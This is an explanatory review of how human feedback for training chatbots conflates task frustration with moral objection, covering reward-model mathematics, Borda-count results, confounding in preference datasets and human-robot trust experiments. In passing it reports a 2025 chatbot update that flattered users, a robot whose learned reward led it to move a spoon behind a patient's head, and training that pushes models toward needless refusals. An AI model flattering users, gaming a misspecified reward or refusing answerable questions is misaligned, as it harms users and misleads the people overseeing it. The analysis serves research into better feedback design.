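# Telling task frustration apart from moral objection in human feedback to AI systems

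## What the two complaints are and how they reach a model

Companies that build AI chatbots ask people to judge the answers, and they use those judgments to train later versions. Most of the judgments are brief, such as a click on a thumbs-down icon, a choice between two answers, or occasionally an angry reply. People who judge an answer negatively may be complaining that the system did the job badly or that it did something they think is morally wrong.

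Suppose a charity worker asks a chatbot for a fundraising email. The draft rambles, doesn't ask for money until the fifth paragraph, and tells the story of a sick child who does not exist. The charity worker clicks thumbs-down. The worker may have disliked only the prose, and would have given a thumbs-up to a tighter draft with the same invented child. Or the worker may have objected to inventing a child, in which case tightening the draft would not have helped. Either way, the company receives one negative rating attached to one prompt and one answer.

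### Frustration and objection

Task frustration is the displeasure a user feels when the system fails to do what they wanted, or blocks it. Psychologists define frustration in general similarly. *Understanding frustration triggers and emotional responses in driving situations* describes it as the emotional state of people who meet obstacles to a goal, which depends on how much they want the goal. *End-user frustrations and failures in digital technology* applies a similar definition to devices and software that fail.

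Moral objection is a judgment that what the system did was wrong, whether or not it served the user's task, so it doesn't require a blocked goal. A closely related concept in the psychology of work is moral anger, which Lindebaum and Geddes (2015), in *The place and role of (moral) anger in organizational behavior studies*, define by four features: it is an aroused emotional state, it stems from the perception that someone has violated a moral standard, the violation affects others more than oneself, and the anger prompts an attempt to put things right even at personal risk. They contrast two incidents. In one, a driver who is late for an appointment signals for a parking space and another car takes it. In the other, the cabin crew on a flight wrongly accuse an elderly passenger of pushing a crew member, and two passengers who saw the contact (Lindebaum was one) step in on her behalf and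 face a threat of police on landing. Unlike the driver, who lost a space he wanted, the two passengers had no goal of their own at stake.

Moral objection includes more than moral anger. It can be calm, as when a paid rater ticks a box marked "harmful" and moves on, and it can concern one's own treatment. Anger also doesn't show that someone has a moral objection. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, covered a report that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, but a person can swear at a machine for deceiving someone or for getting a spreadsheet formula wrong three times in a row. Experiments are needed to find out how far people separate the two reactions when a machine is at fault.

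Performance and acceptability are different properties of an answer, so an answer can do well or badly on each.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Done well | A clear, truthful appeal for money. No complaint. | A moving appeal built on an invented child. Moral objection. |
| Done badly | A truthful appeal that rambles and misspells the charity's name. Task frustration. | A rambling appeal built on an invented child. Either complaint, or both. |

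Someone who reads the answer can make a fair guess at the complaint in three of these cells. In the bottom-right cell, the answer gives grounds for both complaints, so reading it does not show which one prompted the feedback.

### Cases that fit the table badly

A parent asks for the right dose of a painkiller for a toddler, and the chatbot gives the adult dose. The chatbot has failed at the task, and many people would also call this a moral wrong, because anyone who gives out doses for children ought to take more care. People can easily have both reactions at once. Lindebaum and Geddes point out that the driver who lost the parking space also holds somebody responsible for a wrongdoing. Giving the correct dose would mostly resolve both complaints about the chatbot. But if the system cannot reliably get doses right, the frustrated parent still wants a better number, while the objector wants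 the system to stop giving doses and send parents to a pharmacist.

Refusals cause a different difficulty. A refusal declines a request, either on ethical grounds or for lack of ability or information. Suppose a woman asks how much wine is safe with her antidepressant, and the chatbot declines and suggests that she talk to someone she trusts. She is frustrated because it has blocked her goal. She may also think it wrong to treat an adult as a child or a suspect. Lindebaum and Geddes would probably count most anger of this sort as personal, though they allow that a personal affront can raise a general moral issue. For training, it matters that she objects to the refusal itself and thinks the chatbot should have given a straight answer. A developer who takes every moral objection to mean "the system should have declined" will record the opposite of what she meant, which is one reason why votes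 against refusals are hard to interpret.

User feedback can also miss a moral objection when the user is satisfied. Suppose a restaurant owner asks a model for a one-star review of a rival's restaurant that he has never visited. The review is convincing, and he clicks thumbs-up. The rival has grounds to object but never sees the conversation, so the objection will not appear in user feedback unless the owner has second thoughts. A paid rater who reads the exchange might supply it.

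Something similar happened at scale in spring 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Some expert testers had felt that the behavior was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28, four days after the rollout started. This is a milder version of the restaurant case because the risk fell largely on the users themselves, who could at least use the feedback button.

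### The channels

Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features, most of them popular, and found a feedback mechanism in 32. The usual format is a binary vote, most commonly thumbs up or down, often followed by a menu of preset reasons or a text box. The menus always covered aspects of performance such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some products kept a "Report" option on a separate path.

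Frik and colleagues also gave 13 eBay users a prototype and an imagined problem to report. People with an unhelpful or irrelevant answer readily used the thumbs rating. Some who considered their problem more serious, for instance potentially harmful, at first skipped the rating and looked for a way to report the problem. This is weak evidence, since the study was small and tested only one company's prototype. If the pattern is general, though, thumbs-down ratings overrepresent frustration, and a good share of objections are sent elsewhere or never recorded.

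Besides thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, explicit feedback channels include heart reactions, written comments, side-by-side choices that chatbots occasionally show users, and the ratings and comparisons that companies pay annotators to make.

Implicit feedback is a judgment that the developer infers from the user's behavior, such as asking for a new answer to the same prompt (regeneration), rephrasing a request or replying angrily. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists other possible signals: whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) mentions time on the page and closing the tab. A user may close the tab out of disgust or boredom, or because they have finished.

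Follow-up messages give more information because they contain words, but the categories used to classify them tend to concern performance. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adopts a scheme with four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying so and correcting it, and asking for missing information. All four fit a person who still wants the task done. A user who writes "you should not have made up a child" would presumably be placed in the same category as one who writes "that is not the capital of Australia".

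### From a judgment to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to use these records to shape a model's behavior. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data, which show which of two or more responses a person judged better, and train a reward model on them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like that response. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

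The link between a comparison and a score is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, with scores r(a) and r(b),

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing the average of the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across the comparisons. The loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score and shrinks toward zero as the chosen response's lead grows.

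Suppose three of four raters prefer email draft a to draft b. The score gap that best fits those four votes alone is log 3, or about 1.1. The gap is the same whether the three raters liked the prose of a or objected to the invented child in b, because the formula does not include the reason for a choice. Lambert and colleagues make the general point in their 2023 history that even at its best, a preference model combines several different rewards into one function.

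Other information is lost along with the rater's reason. Lambert notes that some annotation interfaces ask how much better one response is, on a scale of up to eight points, and that developers then commonly reduce the answer to chosen and rejected. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that developers filter out or downweight the items on which raters disagree most, so the final score doesn't show whether a judgment was contested. In some of those contested items, one rater may well have been judging the writing and another the deception.

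The formula also uses only the difference between two scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to every score therefore does not change the fit to the data. A comparison records only that one response was judged better than the other, so it cannot show that both were unacceptable.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally distinguishes single ratings, which assign a value to one response, from comparisons, which put two in order. Two deceptive emails can both get a thumbs-down, whereas a comparison between them can't show that both are bad. *KTO* (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method for training directly on good-or-bad labels, on the grounds that they are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons. The GPT-4o update of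 April 2025 included an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's reason was that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", which is true but is about all that a thumbs-down can establish on its own.

When people rate answers one at a time, the effect of the prompt no longer cancels out as it does when they compare two answers to the same prompt. People rate some kinds of conversation more harshly than others, whatever the quality of the answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports this problem in a production chatbot. The ratio of positive to negative labels varied a good deal between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict ratings by recognizing the use instead of assessing the answer. The reward model also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. The developers used their models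 that predict thumbs ratings and continued conversation as an additional score for ranking candidate responses, and did not run reinforcement learning directly against them.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A frustrated person wants the system to do the same task better, while a person with a moral objection wants it to do something else or nothing at all. A developer who confuses the two complaints will train the system in the wrong direction, with different results depending on which complaint was mistaken for the other.

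Suppose a chatbot often makes calculation errors on tax questions. Raters see nothing morally wrong with answering these questions, but they give the faulty answers a thumbs-down. Training on those ratings makes similar attempts less likely and other responses more likely. If the model cannot yet calculate correctly, the responses that avoid a thumbs-down are refusals. Comparisons can have the same effect, since a rater who sees a botched calculation next to a polite refusal will sensibly pick the refusal, because a wrong figure costs money. But the data don't record that the refusal was preferred because the model was incompetent, even though the question was harmless. A reward model may therefore favor refusals on other questions that the system could have learned to answer.

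In the opposite mistake, the charity worker did object to the invented child in the fundraising email, but the developer reads the thumbs-down as a complaint about quality. The developer has the model write new drafts for the same prompt and asks raters which is best written. Every draft invents a child, so the raters can only rank one deception above another. They choose the most affecting draft, the reward model learns to score vivid invention highly, and reinforcement learning makes the system better at it. An honest draft might have prevented this if the raters had been free to prefer it for its honesty.

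The second mistake is probably harder to catch from feedback alone. Some people who meet needless refusals will complain again. But a user who wanted a persuasive email and did not mind how it persuaded will be pleased with the improvement, and the ratings will go up.

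## What preference learning does when the reason for a judgment is missing

A reward model gives each response only one score, so training has to resolve disagreements between people who were judging different things, and developers rarely choose the rule it uses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that this rule is the Borda count, a voting method that ignores how strong an objection is.

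### The hidden-context model

Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a, z) for the utility of an option a, meaning how good it is, under a hidden context z. Hidden context is anything that shaped a judgment but does not reach the reward model. Here z is the criterion the rater applied. A fundraising email about an invented child may have high utility when z is performance and very low utility when z is morality.

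All the reward model can learn from is the pooled result:

p(a, b) = the share of judgments, across all values of z, in which u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), counting a tie as half.

If 70% of judgments go by performance, and the dishonest email beats the honest one on performance, then p is 0.7.

The hidden context can include more than differences between people. A rater who judges prose in the morning and honesty in the afternoon supplies two values of z. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count as hidden context random lapses, facts that the rater knew and the model did not, and the merging of judgments made under different instructions. Their opening example does involve differences between people. A college-admissions chatbot asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and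 prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly benefits the majority but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

### Why the scores follow Borda count

The Borda count of an option is the average probability that a judgment prefers it to the other options. With n options in the set,

BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum of p(a, b) over every option b, where a's comparison with itself counts as 1/2.

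The theorem says that a reward model trained in the standard way scores a above b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b).

The proof is short. Training looks for the scores at which no small change would reduce the loss. For the score of option a, the slope of the loss is proportional to the sum, over the other options b, of

sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b).

Setting this to zero means that the wins the model predicts for option a must add up to the wins a actually had. The model can be wrong about every pair as long as the totals match. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted total, the option with more wins gets the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity back to the mathematician Zermelo.

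The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from the set, and a reward model that can give each response any score. A real reward model computes every score from the same parameters, which can make the ranking worse. Halpern and colleagues report that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, training can rank one response above another even though every annotator preferred the other. So training approximates Borda count, but a real model may depart from it in ways that no annotator's choices support.

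### A worked example

The following case is constructed. Three emails answer the same request. A is skilful but objectionable, B is less skilful and acceptable, and C is useless. Of the judgments, 70% go by performance and rank them A, B, C. The other 30% go by morality and rank them B, C, A, since a useless email at least deceives nobody. Then:

- BC(A) = (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.633
- BC(B) = (0.3 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.600
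- BC(C) = (0.3 + 0.0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.267

With B's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.16 for A and −1.66 for C, so A ranks first. These scores imply that A beats B in 54% of judgments and C in 86%, but the true figure is 70% for both. The first estimate is 16 points too low and the second is 16 points too high, so the errors cancel.

Reinforcement learning can amplify even a small lead like A's 0.16. In the idealized version that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(k × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The value of k sets how strongly training favors high scores. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, then at k = 10 the trained model writes A about five times as often as B.

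Let m be the share of moral judgments. A's count is (2.5 − 2m)/3 and B's is (1.5 + m)/3, so A ranks first until m passes one third. Between one third and two thirds the order is B, A, C, and above two thirds it is the same as the moral ranking. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) gives a general bound on the share of the data at which one criterion determines the whole order. For these three emails, its formula also gives two thirds.

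The one-third threshold depends on which other emails are in the set. Adding a second useless email makes B win by 0.70 to 0.65, although nobody has changed their mind, because B beats the new email every time and A beats it only 70% of the time. Adding a near-copy of A instead raises the share of moral judgments needed to stop A from winning to 37.5%. Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. They also report that many prominent systems reduce each pair to its majority vote before training. A then beats both rivals until moral judgments reach one half. Objectors who supply 40% of the judgments would therefore get their way if the system trained on the individual judgments, but not if it trained on majority votes.

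*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same structure and treats the result as a defect. Three of five people rank three colors blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Borda count picks red, although most people put blue first. That seems odd for colors. But if "blue" is the email with the invented child, and two people in five put it last because it is a lie, many would think red should win. The votes are the same in both cases, so whether the outcome is a mistake depends on the voters' reasons, which are not in the data.

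Borda count also rewards tactical voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose the objectors in the worked example think A is mildly wrong but still better than a useless email. They need half of the judgments to stop A if they vote honestly, but only a third if they pretend to prefer the useless email. People who sincerely rank A last have no such option, since they cannot rank it lower.

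### How strength drops out

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count equals its average position in the rankings across the hidden contexts. An objector ranks option A last, and last place contributes the same amount to its Borda count whether the objector finds the email distasteful or criminal.

Average utility behaves differently. Suppose performance and moral judgments both value B at 6 and C at 0, and performance judgments value A at 10. The table varies only how bad A is for the objectors, who still make up 30%.

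| Value of A to objectors | Average utility of A | Order by average utility | Order by Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6.4 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| −10 | 4.0 | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| −30 | −2.0 | B, C, A | A, B, C |

In the last row the average person is worse off with A than with a useless email, and training still favors A.

Strong approval disappears in the same way as strong objection. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value option b at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values option c at 2. Option a has the highest average value, at 6 compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. Borda count still ranks b first, by 0.60 to 0.57, because hardly anyone ranks b last. A pooled reward model can therefore undervalue an excellent response that some people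 find pointless, as well as overvalue a skilful one that some people find appalling.

### What no method can recover from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues' second theorem proves that no algorithm can always recover average utility from the same data. The proof needs only two options. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everyone, and half of the judgments follow one criterion and half follow another.

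- In one world, b is worth 3 under one criterion and −1 under the other, so its average is 1 and b is better.
- In another world, b is worth 1 under one criterion and −3 under the other, so its average is −1 and a is better.

In both worlds, half of the judgments favor b and half favor a. The algorithm receives identical data, returns identical scores, and is wrong in at least one of the worlds. More comparisons would not help, since the proof already assumes an unlimited number. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) extends the point from single responses to whole models by showing that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always pick the most preferred model. A count of wins doesn't show, for instance, that one of the prompts was a medical question on which an error would be grave.

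These proofs assume that each judgment picks the better option with certainty. Real raters with a faint preference sometimes choose the other option, so their inconsistency carries some information about how strong the preference is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that this information can help very little. In their example, 70% of people prefer an option by a margin of 1 and 30% oppose it by a margin of M. People with a margin of 1 vote for their preferred option about 73% of the time, so the mild majority alone supplies 51% of all votes. The option therefore wins however large M becomes. Objectors who already vote against it almost every time cannot register a stronger objection.

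*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility this can lose. It uses the ratio of the best achievable average to the average that training delivers, in the worst case over possible populations. The ratio depends on β, which measures how decisively people choose the option they prefer. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a worst-case ratio of at least β/2, so some loss is unavoidable. When β is large, the ratio for standard training is about twice that or more. If developers also limit how far the model may drift from its starting point, as they usually do, the ratio can grow exponentially with β, and it is unbounded for some ways of choosing the pairs. These worst-case results are a poor guide to the typical loss.

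Average utility may also be the wrong target. Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a rule that counts intensity gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. Someone with a moral objection may reject averaging altogether, because if inventing a sick child is wrong, it doesn't become right when enough donors enjoy the email. But a developer who wanted to treat moral objections as vetoes couldn't do so either, because the pooled comparisons don't show which votes against A were objections.

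Asking each person for more than one comparison can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter in a population. This works if the hidden context stays the same across a person's comparisons. It would work less well for a rater who judges the prose in one comparison and the honesty in the next.

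### When pooling does no harm

An option's utility in a particular judgment can differ from its average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if these differences are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option, and that distribution meets a mild technical condition, then standard training still ranks the options by average utility. Errors from fatigue, misreading and misclicks suit these assumptions because they can affect any response equally.

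The condition doesn't suit a moral criterion because it excludes objections that apply only to particular responses, as moral objections do. In the last row of the table, performance judgments place A 12 above its average and moral judgments place it 28 below, while the two agree on B and C.

Aouad and colleagues relax the requirement. They consider the case where people's deviations from the average are symmetric, so that for every person who rates a response far below average, someone else rates it equally far above. The majority choice on each pair is then also the choice with the higher average utility. Standard training can still get the order wrong, but their alternative, which uses which response the majority prefers and ignores how large the majority is, gets it right. In a test with simulated personas, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%.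 But objections tend to be lopsided, since few people approve of an invented child as strongly as the objectors disapprove of it.

Pooling is also safe when everyone shares the objection and holds it strongly. Lin and Brown model each rater's utility as a personal part plus a common penalty for unsafe behavior. If the penalty outweighs any possible difference in the personal part, every rater prefers every safe option to every unsafe one, and a reward model with enough data will rank them the same way. They tested this on simulated movement tasks in which the majority group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward still ranked safe behavior above unsafe, although it overrated behavior that served the majority's own goal. The emails in the worked example don't meet this condition because 70% of the judgments came from raters who gave no weight to honesty. If those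 raters had rejected the invented child however polished the email was, A would have lost every comparison.

### When the criterion travels with the topic

Everybody in the worked example judged the same three emails, but chatbot users mostly judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, and people with different aims write different prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyze this with the tools of medical statistics, treating the prompt and the two responses as a treatment and the recorded choice as its outcome. The user's aim is a confounder because it shapes both the prompt and the choice, a problem that clinical trials avoid by assigning the drug at random. In their example, a medical expert asks about niche topics, receives answers full of jargon, and happens to like jargon. A reward model cannot learn from such data whether the jargon was right for the question or just to the expert's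 taste.

Performance and morality are confounded in this way in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, one of the best-known public datasets. It combines comparisons made for helpfulness, mostly on innocent requests, with comparisons made for harmlessness, mostly on attempts to provoke bad behavior. Siththaranjan and colleagues had planned to use the merged data as an example of hidden context, but the type of prompt usually indicated which criterion had been used, and their reward models learned to apply the matching one. To break the link between prompt type and criterion, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

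A model that scores responses to suspicious prompts for harm and responses to innocent ones for helpfulness probably works for much ordinary traffic, but it can err in both directions. A request for a fundraising email looks innocent, so the model would score the draft for helpfulness and give little or no weight to the draft's invented child. A nurse's question about which drug combinations are lethal resembles the provocations, so a refusal would score well however badly she needs the answer.

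What the data lack are the crossed cases, in which someone judges the honesty of an answer to an innocent prompt or the usefulness of an answer to a suspicious one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the presence of such cases overlap. Their guarantee that a reward model can learn what would happen under new combinations rests on several assumptions:

- the recorded choice is the one the rater would make when shown that prompt and those responses;
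- no unrecorded factor shapes both the prompts and the choices;
- some limited set of features captures everything in the text that affects the judgment;
- every combination of those features can occur and, where raters' aims differ, can occur for each aim.

They point out that these conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Still, ordinary chatbot logs probably violate the second and come close to violating the last.

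Recording the criterion does not by itself cure the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the relabeled HH-RLHF data to train a plain reward model that received the criterion as an extra input. When the criterion always matched the type of prompt in training, the model predicted 64.1% of the choices correctly on matched test cases and 54.9% on crossed ones, where guessing would give 50%. When half of the training cases were crossed, the figures were 60.9% and 60.0%. The model needed to know the reason for a judgment, and it also needed examples in which the reason and the topic came apart. (They also built an adversarial version of the model, which tries to strip the topic's influence from the score.)

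Overlap can be insufficient even when every rater has the same aim, because good qualities tend to occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses from 0 to 5 for qualities including truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated comparisons from an artificial rater that weights truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. Each reward model was trained on 15,000 of these comparisons, without the two ratings. The researchers varied how strongly an advantage in one quality correlated with an advantage in the other across the training sets. They then tested each model on data similar to its training set and on a reversed set (correlation −0.8), in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

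| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy with the correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The 0.6 row is the realistic one, since the correlation across the whole dataset is 0.63. But its gap of about eight points overstates the effect of correlation. There is a gap of nearly five points even when the training correlation is zero, presumably because pairs with a trade-off are harder to judge. A fairer measure is the drop down the last column, from 64.5% to 59.7%, which is also nearly five points. That loss is moderate, but it affects the pairs that matter most here. An email that does exactly what the charity worker asked by making something up is high in instruction-following and low in truthfulness.

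Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical problem rather than an impossibility. Under their simplified model, about 30% of pairs involve a trade-off at a correlation of 0.6, and 14% do at 0.9, so a reward model would eventually learn the right weights from a larger dataset. More data cannot help only when the correlation is perfect. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) illustrates that case with comparisons in which an object's size is always paired with the same color. A reward model can fit them all by using color when the person cared about size, and a stated reason would resolve the ambiguity.

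Accuracy on similar data barely changes in the table, so a developer who checks a reward model only against held-out comparisons would get almost no warning. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same problem in simulated robots. Their reward model for a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the model had learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed it. When the robot was trained on this reward with reinforcement learning, it moved the spoon toward the patient's head and even behind it.

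## Experiments on how people react to failing and to wrongdoing machines

When feedback doesn't include a reason, developers could partly infer it if frustrated people and people with moral objections reacted differently, for instance if one group swore and the other left. Psychologists have been trying to distinguish the two reactions for about twenty years, first in how people respond to each other and later in how they respond to robots.

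### Anger at a wrong and anger at a loss

A blocked goal can make people angry as well as frustrated. It is harder to show that a broken moral standard can cause anger by itself, because the victim of an unfair decision has usually lost something too.

Batson, Kennedy and colleagues (2007), in *Anger at unfairness*, distinguished moral outrage, which is anger at the violation of a moral standard, from personal anger at harm to oneself and empathic anger at harm to someone one cares about. In a preliminary and a main experiment, the researchers varied whether the victim of unfair treatment was the participant, another person for whom they had induced empathy, or another person for whom they had not. Participants judged the treatment equally unfair in all three cases, but they got angry mainly when the victim was themselves or the person they had come to care about. If unfairness itself had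 made them angry, they should also have been angry on behalf of the stranger, but they felt little anger in that case.

In other words, people made the moral judgment without the emotion. If chatbot users are similar, their angry messages mostly record their own losses.

*Will Moral Outrage Stand Up?* (2010) extended this work by varying whether the participant or a stranger missed out on something and whether the exclusion was fair. Its premise is that measurement does not seem able to separate personal anger from moral outrage, and that only an experiment that manipulates their causes can. This is a problem for developers because they have only the measurements.

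Later research has found more evidence for moral outrage. *What elicits third-party anger?* (2016) used newspaper articles that separately varied whether someone had violated a moral value and how badly things turned out for others. Readers' anger depended strongly on the violation. The outcome affected their compassion but had little or no significant effect on their anger. *Moral outrage drives the interaction of harm and culpable intent* (2021) found that outrage responded to the combination of a guilty intention and severe harm, whereas anger, contempt and disgust did not. That also suggests the 2010 premise is too pessimistic, since people who report outrage and anger separately seem to mean different things by them.

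So people can be angry on moral grounds alone. But intention also plays a role, which makes anger at machines harder to interpret, because people may doubt that a machine has intentions.

### A scale with two kinds of trust

Experiments on how people react to mach、ine failures mostly measure trust rather than anger. Researchers call a failure of skill a competence or ability violation, and a failure of honesty or principle an integrity violation. Some add benevolence violations, in which the machine disregards the person's interests. These categories are close to the causes of task frustration and moral objection, but trust concerns what someone expects next time, so one bad answer can frustrate a user who still trusts the system.

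The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, is the questionnaire that best fits the distinction. People rate from 0 to 7 how well each of 16 descriptions fits a robot, or mark "Does Not Fit". Eight descriptions, such as "reliable", "consistent" and "skilled", concern performance trust, and the other eight, such as "candid", "principled" and "has integrity", concern moral trust.

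Ullman and Malle (2019), in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, recruited 798 people online and analyzed answers from 759. Each person read a short story about a robot, rated the robot, then read how its behavior had changed and rated it again. In one story, a robot at an airport picks suspicious travelers for pat-downs. In some versions, it went from completing this task 7 times out of 10 to only 4, and in others it began to disregard the airport's procedures.

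The changes in the ratings fell into two groups, one containing all eight performance items and the other all eight moral items, which accounted for 35% and 29% of the variation. But ratings on the four subscales (reliable, capable, sincere and ethical) did not change only with the kind of evidence meant to affect them, and Ullman and Malle describe the similarity between the two broader dimensions as notable. The stories meant to change how capable or sincere the robot seemed had little effect, so the four subscales were not tested equally well.

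The scale has little independent support. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) reports that expert reviewers found no validity test in the published paper on the original version. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes the measure's development. The second version divides moral trust into ethical, transparent and benevolent parts. The database's reviewers found no test of this version's factor structure, reliability or validity in the public paper, which leaves much of the detail to Ullman's dissertation.

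### Equal losses for different reasons

A fair comparison between failure and wrongdoing has to give the participant the same loss from both. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022) does this with a game in which a player and a robot search for hidden targets over ten rounds. The robot commits a performance violation by collecting a target that takes 100 points from the team, and a moral violation by collecting one that also adds 100 points to its own score. After each round, the player accepts or discards the robot's points before seeing what it collected.

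About 100 people played the game online and filled in the Malle and Ullman scale. Trivedi and colleagues report preliminarily that the moral violation had a significant effect on trust. They don't report the size of the effect, so it is not yet clear from the game which kind of violation damages trust more.

Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, used real money. Each of their 44 participants started with $50 and lent some of it, round by round, to a human or a small humanoid robot. The borrower ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes that earned money, then paid some of it back. In the third and fourth rounds, one of three things went wrong:

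- the runner bumped into buildings and missed the boxes (ability);
- the runner did well but paid back less than promised (integrity);
- the runner mostly collected boxes whose earnings it could not share (benevolence).

The lender got back the same amount in each case. Bad running lowered ratings of the runner's ability more than the other two violations did. But all three violations, including bad running, lowered ratings of integrity and benevolence, with no significant difference between the violations. People also lent less after each violation, again with no significant difference. With 44 people spread over six groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and Alarcon and colleagues call it underpowered.

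*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) describes an online experiment with the same three violations and only human partners. Incompetence had the strongest effect on every rating and on the money people risked. This may be specific to the game, because a lender loses money if the runner cannot find the boxes, however honest the runner is.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, kept the event the same and changed only the explanation for it. Their 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, followed a guide, either a virtual soldier or a four-legged robot, on two simulated military missions. On each mission, an explosive went off a few meters ahead. The guide later explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Each participant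 heard one explanation per mission.

| Rating of the guide (1 to 5) | Before and after "my sensor was too weak" | Before and after "we were losing time" |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4, then 3.0 | 2.4, then 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.1, then 3.8 | 3.2, then 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0, then 3.8 | 3.1, then 3.2 |

Admitting an error raised all three ratings, whereas admitting a choice raised only the ability rating, and the benevolence rating fell further. The pattern was the same for the soldier and the robot, so these participants, at least, seem to have held the robot responsible for its priorities. The experiment is a mild test of moral objection, though, because a guide who accepts some risk to finish a mission on time has not clearly done wrong.

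Ratings on the two missions were almost identical before the explanation. Chatbot users usually don't get an explanation. Someone who finds an invented court case in an answer can't tell whether the system made a mistake or was built to sound confident regardless of accuracy, and their complaint may depend on which they assume.

### Retaliation and repair

*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) reports the clearest difference in behavior. In the experiment, 82 people played a shooting game on tablets against a small humanoid robot, which promised not to freeze the player's spaceship and then froze it. The robot then exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button for about half of the players, and celebrated for the rest.

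Players later received power-ups, and could use each one either to score points or to freeze the robot. Taking revenge by freezing the robot meant giving up points, because it brought in about 58 on average, compared with 90 for the alternative. At the first opportunity, 45% of the players who had heard the robot celebrate froze it (18 people), compared with 21% of those who had heard it blame a mistake (9 people). The gap disappeared over the next two opportunities, where the rates work out at about 19% and 21%. Some of the initial gap may be due to the gloating, which was insulting as well as dishonest.

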